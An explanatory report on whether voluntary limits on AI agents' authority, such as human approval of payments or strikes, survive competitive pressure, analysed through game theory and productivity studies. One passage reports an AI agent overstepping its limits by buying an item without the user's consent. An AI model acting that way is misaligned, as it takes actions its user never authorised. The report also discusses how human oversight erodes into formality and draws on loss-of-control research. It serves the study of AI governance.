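# Unilateral defection and the stability of voluntary limits on AI authority

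## What is a voluntary limit on AI authority, and what counts as defecting from it?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that uses tools to carry out tasks such as sending messages, running code, moving files and placing orders. Whoever deploys an agent must decide how much of this it may do without asking. A company can let an agent prepare payments but have an accountant send them, and an armed force can let software propose targets but leave the order to fire with an officer. Many organisations set such limits although no law requires them to. However, a rival that drops the human step may work faster and with fewer staff, and if the gain is large enough, the others may never catch up. The question is whether voluntary limits last under those conditions.

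This report covers limits on what AI systems may do. Limits on how capable a system developers may build, such as a pause in training, are a separate matter, though public debate often conflates the two.

### Authority and capability

An AI system's authority is the permission and access that let it take consequential actions without prior human approval. Two copies of the same model can have the same skill and error rate but different authority. For example, one copy might read a supplier's invoice and fill in the bank form, then leave the draft for an employee to decide whether to send. Another copy might have the credentials for the account and send the money itself. If the first copy misreads an account number, the employee can catch the mistake before any money is sent. If the second copy makes the same mistake, the money leaves the account before anyone has checked the payment.

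The definition needs both permission and access. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes "permissions" (what a system is authorised to do) from "affordances" (the resources and openings through which it can affect the world). An agent may be able to read a social media site without having permission to post there, or have permission to post but no connection to the site. The word "consequential" matters too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists initiating financial transactions among an AI system's possible permissions, and adds that the importance of the surrounding systems, such as energy grids, affects how bad a failure can be. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) puts much weight on whether an act can be undone, so a financial trade or a deleted database calls for stricter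 control than a drafted email.

An AI agent's authority can vary while its capability stays fixed. In a thought experiment in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) hold the model, its tools, its computer and the user's request constant and describe five versions of the agent, with the user acting as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. As operator, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search queries. As consultant, the user comments on a plan that the agent draws up and carries out, and may have no way to take over the work.

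*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme from the oil company ExxonMobil with two five-step scales, one for what an agent can do and one for what it may do. Capability limits how much permission an agent can have but does not entitle it to that much, so an agent, like an employee, may be able to do a job alone and still have to ask first. At the middle step of the permission scale, an agent may act only if a person approves the action, the action is reversible, or a safeguard is in place. One step higher, people set goals and constraints but no longer approve individual actions. The company applied the scheme to a data engineering agent already in use and gave it less permission than its abilities would have allowed. This shows that a large firm can withhold authority from a capable system, but it is little evidence of whether the firm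 would keep doing so if a competitor did not.

Delegation means giving an AI system authority that a person or an organisation held before. An accounts office delegates when it gives the system its bank credentials, even if the model stays the same. If the office installs a better model but an employee still approves payments, it has not delegated, at least on paper.

### Why withhold authority at all?

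Some arguments about AI safety depend on the gap between capability and authority. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep growing without limit, but they deny that power, the ability to change one's environment, has to grow with them. They argue that an organisation gives a system consequential decisions only after the system has performed reliably where less was at stake, so a robot that stole paperclips because someone asked for them quickly would never be given such decisions.

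*The Loss of Control Playbook* recommends a similar remedy but starts from a more pessimistic premise. Researchers disagree about which capabilities could lead to a loss of human control, and at what threshold, so the report recommends limits that people can impose today on where they deploy a system, what it can access and what it may do.

Both arguments depend on restraint by actors who could delegate more to AI. A cautious company's approval rule does nothing to contain an untested system that a rival has connected to the power grid. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to provide most of this restraint, with help from regulation, because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be profitable; they leave military AI out of their analysis. The *Playbook* expects economic and strategic pressure to erode the restrictions over time. Both are forecasts, and much of the disagreement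 depends on who is harmed by the errors. A firm has a reason to wait for a reliable agent if it suffers from the agent's mistakes, but much less reason if those mistakes harm strangers or show up only after it has taken the market.

Some dangers would remain even if everyone kept to the limits. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People can lose that ability through disruption, even if no AI system gains control of anything.

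### Formal and real authority

A rule requiring human approval can also stay in force while the AI system effectively makes the decisions. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". An employee who signs whatever payment the system proposes holds only formal authority.

Their model explains why a sensible superior may end up in that position. A superior and a subordinate choose among projects that look alike until somebody investigates. The superior learns the truth with probability *E*, the subordinate with probability *e*, and each finds the investigating costly. The superior's favourite project would earn her *B*. The subordinate's favourite would earn her *αB* on average, where *α* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree. If she keeps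 the right to decide, her expected payoff is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*),

where *g*(*E*) is the cost of her own investigation. When she knows the facts, she picks her favourite. When she does not and the subordinate does, she approves his proposal, because *αB* is better than nothing and a blind choice could be worse. So with probability (1 − *E*)*e* he decides, though nobody has transferred any right to him.

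The benefit to the superior of a little more checking is (1 − *αe*)*B*, and she stops where this equals the added burden. The benefit is 0.75*B* if *α* and *e* are both 0.5, but just under 0.1*B* if both are 0.95. She therefore gains less from checking a subordinate who is better informed and better aligned. Overload and urgency also reduce checking, because they make it more burdensome.

If the subordinate is an AI system, approval becomes more of a formality as the system improves, even though the rule hasn't changed and nobody has been negligent. In the original model, a human subordinate works harder when the superior interferes less, which makes up for some of the superior's lost control. An AI system may not respond this way, but the argument about checking requires only that the reviewer's time be scarce. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies the distinction directly to AI,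 arguing that a system that supplies the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep final approval.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment on how people handle such approvals. Participants who had to rule on every action of an agent approved 96 of the 238 actions that the researchers classed as overreach, or 40%. Other participants wrote permission rules beforehand and answered only the prompts that their rules produced. They approved 133 of 199, or 67%. The rates are not strictly comparable, because the rules had already sorted the actions, but even 40% is a poor result for a safeguard.

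*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval. The reports suggest that users did this to avoid hundreds of prompts per session, but they don't show how common the habit is among users who had no accident. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, likewise warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

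*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) states that a person's approval is more than a formality only if they can inspect the evidence, ask for further checks and override the recommendation in practice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that the person needs competence and time, and that written restrictions work only where procedures and technical controls enforce them. Two rivals with the same written rule may therefore have delegated very different amounts of authority to AI.

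### The forms a limit takes

A voluntary limit is a restriction on AI authority that an actor adopts without legal compulsion. By contrast, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can oversee, intervene in and interrupt a high-risk AI system, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains. Where that duty applies, a company that keeps a person in charge is obeying the law. Voluntary limits take several forms, which differ in who has the power to end them.

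| Form | Who adopts it | Who can withdraw it | Who can breach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal approval rule | The organisation that uses the system | Its own management | Managers who make quiet exceptions; staff who approve unread |
| Usage policy | The supplier | The supplier, by issuing a new version | Customers; the supplier, by making secret exceptions |
| Contract term | Supplier and customer | Both by agreement, or one by ending the contract where its terms allow | Either party |
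| Military directive | A defence ministry or command | The issuing authority or its superiors | Commanders and units |
| Interstate pledge | Governments | Each government, for itself | Any government, or forces and contractors under it |

An internal rule is the easiest to drop, because the managers it burdens can also abolish it. In the scheme that Zheng and colleagues describe, this flexibility is even an advantage, because the firm can raise or lower an agent's permitted level without reassessing what the agent can do. A contract is voluntary when the parties sign it, but afterwards either party may sue if the other breaks it.

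A supplier's usage policies can also limit what its customers do with AI. Park points out that a customer of a commercial model can change prompts and workflows but cannot relax what the supplier has trained into it. He is discussing the recommendations a model will give, but the same holds for actions that a supplier blocks by technical means. One company's limit can therefore bind thousands of customers until they find another supplier. A customer with enough power may instead press for different terms, and the dispute between the AI developer Anthropic and the Pentagon concerned limits of this kind.

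### Withdrawal, breach and erosion

Unilateral defection means that one actor gives AI more authority than a shared limit allows while the others still keep to it. Actors may share a limit by agreement, or because each restrains itself in the same way and counts on the others to do so. A firm that drops a rule no rival ever had is changing its policy but not defecting, because the limit was never shared.

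An actor can defect openly by announcing that the limit no longer binds it and then handing the authority to AI, so rivals at least know that it has defected. Open defection may not break a promise, because some companies' limits include a competitor clause, which lets them relax the limit if rivals do not keep a comparable one.

In a secret breach, a company leaves its published rule in place but gives its agents more authority than the rule allows. Its competitors continue to accept the disadvantages of a restraint they wrongly believe is mutual.

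A limit can erode gradually without anyone deciding to defect. The accounts office takes on twice as many payments with the same staff, someone raises the amount below which payments go unreviewed, and the employee starts using the "always allow" button. After a year the system is in effect making the payments, and no one can say when that began. It seems right to count this as defection once the system has more authority than the shared limit was meant to allow, even if nobody intended it, because rivals face the same faster competitor either way.

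An actor can delegate more to AI and still keep a voluntary limit if it follows a shared rule for when the limit loosens. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for example, holds that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them, and recommends that approval requirements relax as agents demonstrate reliability. The difficulty is that the document has agent developers use performance data to decide when requirements can relax, and developers have a stake in that decision.

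An AI system overstepping its limit is different from a company choosing to loosen that limit. *The Loss of Control Playbook* describes how OpenAI's agent Operator bought something for a user who had asked it only to find the cheapest option, although OpenAI had trained it to seek consent before purchases. OpenAI's safeguard failed; the company had not chosen to delegate more. An outsider who sees only the purchase may be unable to tell whether a safeguard failed or the company secretly broke its commitment.

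### Best replies and equilibrium

In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, an actor's best reply is the choice that serves it best given what the others do. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which everyone is making a best reply, so no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. Suppose two payment firms each keep an employee at the approval step. If either firm would gain by removing its employee while the other kept theirs, mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, even if both firms have promised it.

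An equilibrium is not necessarily a good outcome. Both firms may remove their employees and come to regret it, and the result may still be an equilibrium, because a firm that brought its employee back alone would lose customers to the other. Economists call it a collective action problem when all members of a group would be better off if they all cooperated, but each has a reason not to. Overfishing is the standard example, since each boat gains from one more catch even though all of them would benefit if there were more fish in the sea.

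Limits on AI authority need not have this structure. If an unsupervised agent loses more money through errors than the firm saves in wages and time, keeping the employee is the firm's best choice whatever a rival does, and restraint requires no agreement. But as the agent's errors become rarer, the employee prevents fewer losses while costing as much as before, so a limit that was an equilibrium with one generation of models may not be one with the next.

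## What does an actor gain by delegating more than its rivals?

Suppose an accounts office has an AI agent that prepares each payment in one minute. The draft then waits four hours for an employee, who spends two minutes approving it. If the office lets the agent send the money itself, it saves two minutes of wages per payment and the supplier gets paid four hours sooner. The office can also handle more payments without hiring. One employee can approve at most 240 payments in an eight-hour day, but the office can run another copy of the agent for the price of the computing.

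These savings are in addition to any gains the office made by installing the agent. A rival that keeps its approval rule may use the same agent, so the reward for defecting is only the gain from dropping human approval. Most published figures on AI and productivity measure the effect of using AI at all, so they are a poor guide to that reward.

### The argument that strict oversight becomes uncompetitive

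*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition will push firms to hand over authority to AI. The paper predicts that AI systems will eventually make better and faster decisions than people about investments, supply chains and the use of resources. A company that insisted on strict human oversight would then fall behind companies willing to give it up, perhaps so far that it could no longer compete.

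Firms also gain from delegating because they can copy an AI system for the cost of computing and run the copies day and night, whereas each human expert takes years to train. Investors therefore have reason to move their money to firms that depend less on people. Employers must also meet minimum wage and safety rules and pay social contributions for human staff, but they have very few such obligations for AI. Once people expect machines to take over a task, firms and workers stop investing in the skills it needs, so fewer people can do it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that close oversight would keep people in control even where a firm paid for it, because AI labour will be too fast, too large in scale and too complex for people to follow.

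*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues similarly that no manager sets out to surrender authority, but refusing to do so immediately puts a firm at an economic disadvantage, and once AI-run operations set the pace, other firms need more AI just to keep up.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is probably the strongest published reply to Kulveit and colleagues. It accepts much of the economics but rejects the conclusion. It argues that even if AI systems earned high wages, people could tax that income at more than 50% and distribute the revenue among themselves. Humans would stay rich, so their demand would still shape culture. The reply concedes that economic power may become very concentrated, though still among humans.

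This is a good answer to the claim that humanity as a whole loses control, but it does not address the premise about firms. A careful company could lose its market to a careless one even in a world where people own everything and tax AI heavily. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) is more relevant to that premise, because it observes that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while agents still made costly mistakes, firms with human reviewers might never fall behind.

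Another objection comes from the economics of production. Work usually passes through several stages, and speeding up one achieves little if the next is no faster. Unlike the reply about taxation, this objection has data behind it, mostly from software.

### What the commercial evidence measures

Software development is a useful case because human approval leaves a record. A developer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and a colleague normally reviews it before it becomes part of the product.

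*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output per engineer within a year. Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI may not account for the whole increase, so the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adoption with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold gain. The exact size is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them. The company was also an unusually favourable site, with no limits on spending for AI tools.

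So far this is an effect of using AI, but the study also recorded how human review changed. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with any comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%, and late in the period the company began approving some changes automatically.

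He and colleagues did not estimate what the company gained by relaxing human review, but their figures allow a rough guess. If the reviewers were working at their limit, lowering the share of pull requests they reviewed from 89% to 68% let the company handle about 30% more changes with the same number of reviews (89/68 ≈ 1.3). If a review counts only when the reviewer writes something, the factor is 39/21, or nearly 1.9. Both estimates are uncertain because the company could have moved more developers to reviewing, and a count of pull requests is a poor measure of their value.

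Early in 2026 waiting times for the slowest changes began to fall again, but changes that received a substantive human review still took around 73 hours at the 90th percentile, compared with about 63 before the surge. The company had recovered its speed by sending fewer changes through careful human review.

It saw no obvious penalty for this. Developers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes did not lead to unusually many bug fixes in the following two weeks. He and his colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and incidents. Still, a manager looking at the figures would have seen more output and no visible harm, and limits erode easily under those conditions.

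*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-hosting platform. Each developer who adopted an AI tool was matched with a similar one from the same calendar week a year earlier. Developers who used every generation of tools, including agents that work unattended, made 180% more commits (saved bundles of changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but put out only 30% more releases. The researchers also found more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

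Their explanation is that human work at the later stages holds the gains back. In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage before it with further effort, such as review. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one can replace the other. They estimate it at 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for review. If the earlier stage becomes infinitely productive while human effort at the next stage stays fixed, output at the next stage can grow at most by the factor

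(1 − *θ*)^(*σ*/(*σ* − 1)),

where *θ* is roughly the percentage rise in the next stage's output when the earlier stage produces 1% more. With *σ* at 0.25 the exponent is −1/3. If *θ* is 0.5, unlimited free code raises output at the next stage by only 26%. If *θ* is 0.9, output slightly more than doubles.

This seems to weaken the argument of Kulveit and colleagues only if people remain at the next stage. In the same model, AI output counts for nothing until somebody has reviewed it, and a parameter sets how much output an hour of review can clear. If that parameter goes to infinity, review is no longer necessary and the ceiling at that stage disappears. As AI improves at the earlier stages, more work waits for review, and a firm would gain more by removing the reviewer. So the objection is a good reason to expect modest gains from supervised AI, but it also explains why firms would want to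 stop supervising it.

The model probably overstates that temptation. It treats unreviewed output as equal in quality to reviewed output once review is unnecessary. A firm that removes one bottleneck may also run into another. For example, a company gains little by releasing additional apps sooner if customers do not use them.

Profits are closer to what a firm cares about. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June. Among respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of all respondents who attributed any operating profit to AI stayed at 37%. About 6% attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and called its value significant. This group was more likely than the others to have worked out how and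 when a person must check a model's output.

That last finding is some evidence against the view that oversight is only a burden. It is weak evidence because it comes from 92 respondents judging their own organisations, and a rule that requires human checks in some cases also permits skipping them in others. The survey measures adoption and reported profit, and the GitHub data measure adoption and output. Of the three sources, only He and colleagues observed a decline in human approval, and it occurred alongside growth in AI use.

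### Speed in combat

Armed forces have a more obvious reason to stop waiting for human approval. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers three kilometres in the ten seconds an officer takes to decide, and an operator cannot approve anything if the enemy has jammed the radio link. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a modern force without AI would be outmatched, so governments would in effect have to rely on automated defences. The argument is general and does not draw on combat data. It is also about whether a force has AI, and an army can have a great deal of AI while an officer still decides when to fire.

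The war in Ukraine is the natural place to look for data, particularly on the hit rates of drones with and without autonomous terminal guidance, which steers the drone over the last stretch to its target. Where an operator selects the target before the guidance takes over, an accurate comparison of these rates would show the benefit of automated steering, but not what an army gains by letting the drone choose the target.

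Wartime hit rates are also hard to trust because manufacturers and military units benefit from reporting success, crews may reserve the better drones for particular targets, and jamming varies along the front. A useful study would compare, under similar conditions, crews that must confirm every target with crews whose drones select their own, but armies have little reason to publish one. A large military gain from delegation is plausible where seconds matter, but its size is unknown.

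### Why checking stays expensive

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the cost of having a machine carry out a task is falling much faster than the cost of verifying the result. Carrying out the task gets cheaper as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, but verification depends on human time and experience and on how long the consequences take to appear.

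The first popular uses of AI, such as chat, images and short pieces of code, produced output that a person can judge in seconds. An agent that works for days on a company's supply contracts may complete the work for almost nothing, but a person checking it would have to retrace much of what the agent did. Catalini and colleagues call the tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify the "Runaway Risk Zone". They expect firms to find it privately rational to use AI for these tasks without checking, because the firm keeps the gains and passes part of the risk to others.

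Firms may not stop checking AI output altogether. If anyone can produce output cheaply, customers may pay more for output that somebody has verified and will take responsibility for, and a firm could specialize in selling it. How much this helps depends on whether customers can tell verified output from unverified output. They may not care about the difference when the harm falls on third parties.

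A firm could also have a second AI system check the first, as the company that He and colleagues studied largely did. Catalini and colleagues warn that this produces false confidence if the two systems share blind spots. Their framework is theoretical and assumes that checking will remain limited by human time. That assumption is probably wrong for tasks where automated tests catch nearly every important error.

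Human checking may also get worse. Catalini and colleagues point out that firms train senior reviewers by giving junior staff routine work, so a firm that automates that work loses its future reviewers. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that extended use of AI erodes the mental capacities that oversight requires. If that is right, a company that keeps its approval rule gets less protection from it each year while spending the same amount on it.

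According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, the pay needed for consistent oversight also rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. A simple example, not taken from their research, shows how this can happen. Suppose a reviewer saves effort worth $1 by skipping a check, and her employer finds out and dismisses her only if an error gets through. If one output in ten is wrong, she will do the check as long as the job is worth at least $10 more to her than the alternative. If one output in a thousand is wrong, that difference has to be at least $1,000.

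Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task herself, delegate it to an AI system and check the result, or delegate it without checking. In this model too, better AI makes checking less worthwhile. With their illustrative payoffs, and with the worker's ability parameters for checking and for doing the task both set to 0.5, her best level of checking on a scale from 0 to 1 is 0.67 when the AI succeeds 65% of the time and 0.26 when it succeeds 80% of the time. It is zero at success rates of 87.5% and above, although an AI with an 87.5% success rate still fails one time in eight.

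She is neither lazy nor mistaken about the AI, but she weighs only her own loss from a failure, which is 6 in the example, and ignores her institution's loss of 12. In much the same way, a firm weighs its own losses but not those of people outside it.

### One firm's calculation

Let *g* be what a firm gains per year by dropping the human step, and let *p* be the yearly chance that the extra authority leads to a disaster. *L* is the total loss from that disaster, and *s* is the share of the loss that the firm itself bears. A firm that cares only about its expected profit delegates if

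*g* > *p* × *L* × *s*.

Suppose the gain is $10 million a year, the disaster would cost $10 billion, and the firm would bear 5% of that, or $500 million. These figures are invented, but a 5% share is plausible because a company worth $500 million cannot lose more than that, however much damage it does. The firm delegates once *p* falls below 2%, since 2% of $500 million is $10 million. If it had to bear the whole loss, it would wait until *p* fell below 0.1%.

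| Yearly chance of disaster | Firm's expected loss | Total expected loss | Does the firm delegate? | Does the gain cover the total? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $25 million | $500 million | No | No |
| 1% | $5 million | $100 million | Yes | No |
| 0.2% | $1 million | $20 million | Yes | No |
| 0.05% | $0.25 million | $5 million | Yes | Yes |

Between 0.1% and 2%, the firm makes a profit by imposing a larger expected loss on others. At 1%, for example, outsiders bear an external cost of $95 million a year in expected loss so that the firm can gain $10 million. The ratio between the two thresholds depends only on the firm's share of the loss, *s*. They differ by a factor of 20 when *s* is 5%, and would differ by a factor of two if it were 50%. Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that markets will restrain firms holds only if *s* is close to 1.

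When firms limit delegation because their systems are unreliable, a more reliable model can increase the expected loss by leading them to drop the limit. While *p* is above 2%, the firm keeps its employee at the approval step, and the expected loss from this kind of delegation is zero. When a better model brings *p* just below 2%, the firm removes her, and the total expected loss jumps to almost $200 million a year. Further improvements reduce that loss, but *p* has to fall another twentyfold before the gain from delegating covers it.

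Better models may also raise *g*, since they can do more useful things with their authority. If the gain rises to $50 million, the firm accepts a 10% yearly chance of disaster. But *L* will probably rise too as agents get access to more important systems, which would lower the chance the firm accepts.

The firm can't tell from its own experience how much risk it is running. A firm with a 2% yearly chance of disaster gets through ten years without one about 82% of the time, and a firm with a 0.1% chance does so 99% of the time. A decade without a disaster is therefore likely in either case, and managers who take it as proof of safety may be underestimating the risk by a factor of 20.

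The formula simplifies how real firms decide. Managers may fear for their reputations or refuse on principle to take the risk, and nobody knows *p* or *L* precisely. The formula also leaves out rivals' actions, which can change the gain. Some limits have nothing to do with error rates. If customers want a named person to answer for every payment, the office has a reason to keep its employee even if the agent never makes a mistake.

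### A marginal gain or a decisive advantage?

A firm that earns an extra $10 million a year, or handles 30% more work, has made a marginal gain. Its rivals are worse off, but they can still copy it. A decisive advantage is a lead so large that rivals can no longer catch up with the defector or punish it. This is a weaker condition than the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", which *Counter considerations on AI arms races* explains as a lead sufficient for complete world domination. A payments company could have a decisive advantage in its market without threatening any government.

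The firm in the example above can lose at most $500 million. If defection would win it a market worth more than that, it delegates at any value of *p*, even if disaster is certain. Fear of an accident may therefore not restrain an actor that expects to win everything, although it can restrain one that expects a marginal gain.

The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes a "massive first-mover advantage" for whoever first develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work. On this view, the winner's monopoly would last almost indefinitely, and each side has reason to launch an unsafe system before the other does. These claims are untested because nobody has yet observed the effects of AGI.

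Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that people who favour a race underestimate its risks, overestimate the private benefits of winning, and neglect alternatives such as international cooperation and carefully designed deterrence. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* adds a historical comparison. Thomas Edison grew rich from electricity, but his lead did not change the balance of power, and every developed country has electricity today. The essay makes this comparison supposing that AI is no more important than electricity, cars or computers, an assumption that people who expect a decisive advantage reject.

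These arguments all concern the race to build more capable systems. A decisive advantage should be harder to get through delegation. A rival that lacks a capable model may need years and billions of dollars to build one, but a rival that has the same model and withholds authority from it can change the permissions in an afternoon. Suppose a firm drops human review, handles 30% more work as a result, and keeps its lead for six months before a competitor does the same. The firm gains less than two months' worth of extra output, which is worth having but not enough to put a healthy competitor out of business.

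Delegating more than its rivals could give an actor a large advantage in two kinds of case. In the first, the gain compounds, as it might if a company let AI agents run its research without waiting for approval and used each result to speed up the next. If the company grew 5% a month and a rival grew 3%, and they started level, the company would be 26% ahead after one year and more than three times as large after five. The rival could still copy the approach at any point, unless the company had by then acquired chips, customers or knowledge that the rival could not get. The second case is a single irreversible act, such as a military strike that destroys the opponent's ability to retaliate. Even an advantage lasting only a few minutes could be decisive in that case.

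None of the evidence in this section shows a decisive advantage from delegation. The commercial studies found moderate gains in finished output and no increase in the share of organisations that report profits from AI, and no measurements support the military argument. This does not rule out a decisive advantage from later systems, since the studies covered AI that people still mostly supervised.

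An actor may defect because it wrongly believes that doing so would give it a decisive advantage. In a mathematical model of the race to AGI from the research organisation RAND, each side weighs the perceived benefits of moving first against the perceived risks. Likewise, a government that wrongly believes weapons operating without human supervision would win the next war has as much reason to build them as a government that is right.

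## When is restraint an equilibrium?

Suppose the two payment firms from the earlier example each earn 3 a year when both keep an employee at the approval step. If firm A lets its agents send money without approval while firm B keeps its employee, A earns 5, and B loses its customers and earns 0. If both remove the employee, neither is faster than the other, they pass the savings on to customers because they compete, and each earns 1. The table shows these invented payoffs, with A's first.

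| | B restrains | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, A earns more by defecting whatever B does. If B restrains, A earns 5 by defecting instead of 3, and if B defects, A earns 1 instead of 0. The same is true of B, so both defect and earn 1, although each would earn 3 if both restrained.

The payoffs so far leave out the danger that gave the firms a reason for the limit. Suppose an unsupervised agent could bring down the payment network that both firms use. Let *d*₁ be each firm's expected loss from this when one of them has defected, and *d*₂ its expected loss when both have. A's payoffs are now:

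| | B restrains | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3 | 0 − *d*₁ |
| A defects | 5 − *d*₁ | 1 − *d*₂ |

If B restrains, A does best to restrain when 3 > 5 − *d*₁, which means *d*₁ > 2. If B defects, A does best to restrain when 0 − *d*₁ > 1 − *d*₂, which means *d*₂ − *d*₁ > 1. The second condition depends only on the additional loss from A's defection, because B's defection has already exposed both firms to *d*₁. Neither condition includes harm to anyone other than the two firms, however large.

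### Four games from one table

The two tests can each come out either way, which gives four games.

| *d*₁ | *d*₂ | Both restrain | Lone defector | Lone restrainer | Both defect | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 4 | −1 | −0.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3 | 3.5 | 3 | 2 | −3 | −2.5 | Assurance game |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | −1 | −3 | Chicken |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 2 | −3 | −5 | Restraint always pays |

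In the first row, the firms face a real risk and defect anyway. In the assurance game, each firm's best reply is to do what the other does, so there are two equilibria, and the firms may end up in the worse one because each expects the other to defect. In the equilibria of chicken, one firm defects and the other keeps the limit, so a limit that both firms keep is unstable. Each firm also has a reason to hurry, because the first to visibly drop the human step gets 4 and leaves the other to choose between −1 and −3. In the last row, each firm would keep the limit without a promise from the other.

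Which game the firms are in depends on how their risks combine. If one unsupervised agent is enough to bring down the network and a second adds almost nothing, *d*₂ is about equal to *d*₁. The second test then fails however bad the disaster is, and only the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game are possible. If each firm's agents cause separate accidents, *d*₂ is roughly twice *d*₁. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma if *d*₁ is below 1 and chicken if it is between 1 and 2. If *d*₁ is above 2, restraint is always the better choice.

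*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the size of a catastrophe does not deter anyone from racing to build AGI, because the loss falls on every player and so cancels out of the conditions that determine when they act. In the payment example, the loss cancels if A expects B to defect and *d*₁ equals *d*₂, because A then compares −*d*₁ with 1 − *d*₁. It does not cancel if B restrains, since A's own defection would then create the risk. The argument therefore works only for players who expect their rivals to go ahead regardless.

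People disagree about which game AI developers are playing. *Against racing to AGI* sets out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and rejects it, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, begin with two remarks from January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause, said "I think so", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that. Fudenberg and Koh infer that each firm would slow down if its rivals did, which would make this an assurance game. The remarks are weak evidence for that, because a firm in a prisoner's dilemma also prefers mutual restraint to mutual defection. It could honestly give the same answer and still defect once its rivals had paused.

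### How much trust does restraint need?

In an assurance game, a firm's best choice depends on the probability *t* it assigns to the other firm showing restraint. With *d*₁ at 3 and *d*₂ at 3.5, the expected payoff is 3*t* − 3(1 − *t*) from restraint and 2*t* − 2.5(1 − *t*) from defection, so restraint is better if *t* is above one third. With *d*₁ at 2.2 and *d*₂ at 2.7, the game is still an assurance game, but *t* must exceed 71%. A firm that was 60% sure its rival would show restraint would therefore keep its employee in the first case and remove her in the second.

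Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, put this in general form. Their subject is how much companies invest in making AI systems safe, but the algebra is the same for limits on authority. Write *a* for the payoff from mutual restraint, *b* for restraining alone, *c* for defecting alone and *d* for mutual defection. A company restrains if

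*ta* + (1 − *t*)*b* > *tc* + (1 − *t*)*d*.

Each of the five quantities gives one factor that favours cooperation. The examples in the last column are for the payment firms.

| Factor | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | *t* rises | B lets an auditor inspect its agents' permissions |
| Shared upside | *a* rises | Insurers charge both firms less while people approve payments |
| Low exposure | *b* rises | Long contracts keep customers with the slower firm |
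| Low advantage | *c* falls | Customers leave a firm that drops human approval |
| Shared downside | *d* falls | Both firms expect costly regulation if neither restrains |

The factors can conflict. A higher *d*₁ reduces the advantage of defecting alone, but it also increases the exposure of a firm that restrains alone. In chicken, trust makes a firm less likely to restrain, an exception that Askell and her colleagues acknowledge. With *d*₁ at 1 and *d*₂ at 4, a firm restrains only if it thinks the chance that its rival will restrain is below two thirds, so an auditor who certified that B was keeping its limit would give A a reason to drop its own.

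Askell and colleagues also concede that a company may defect without intending to, and that there may be no clear line between keeping an agreement and breaking it.

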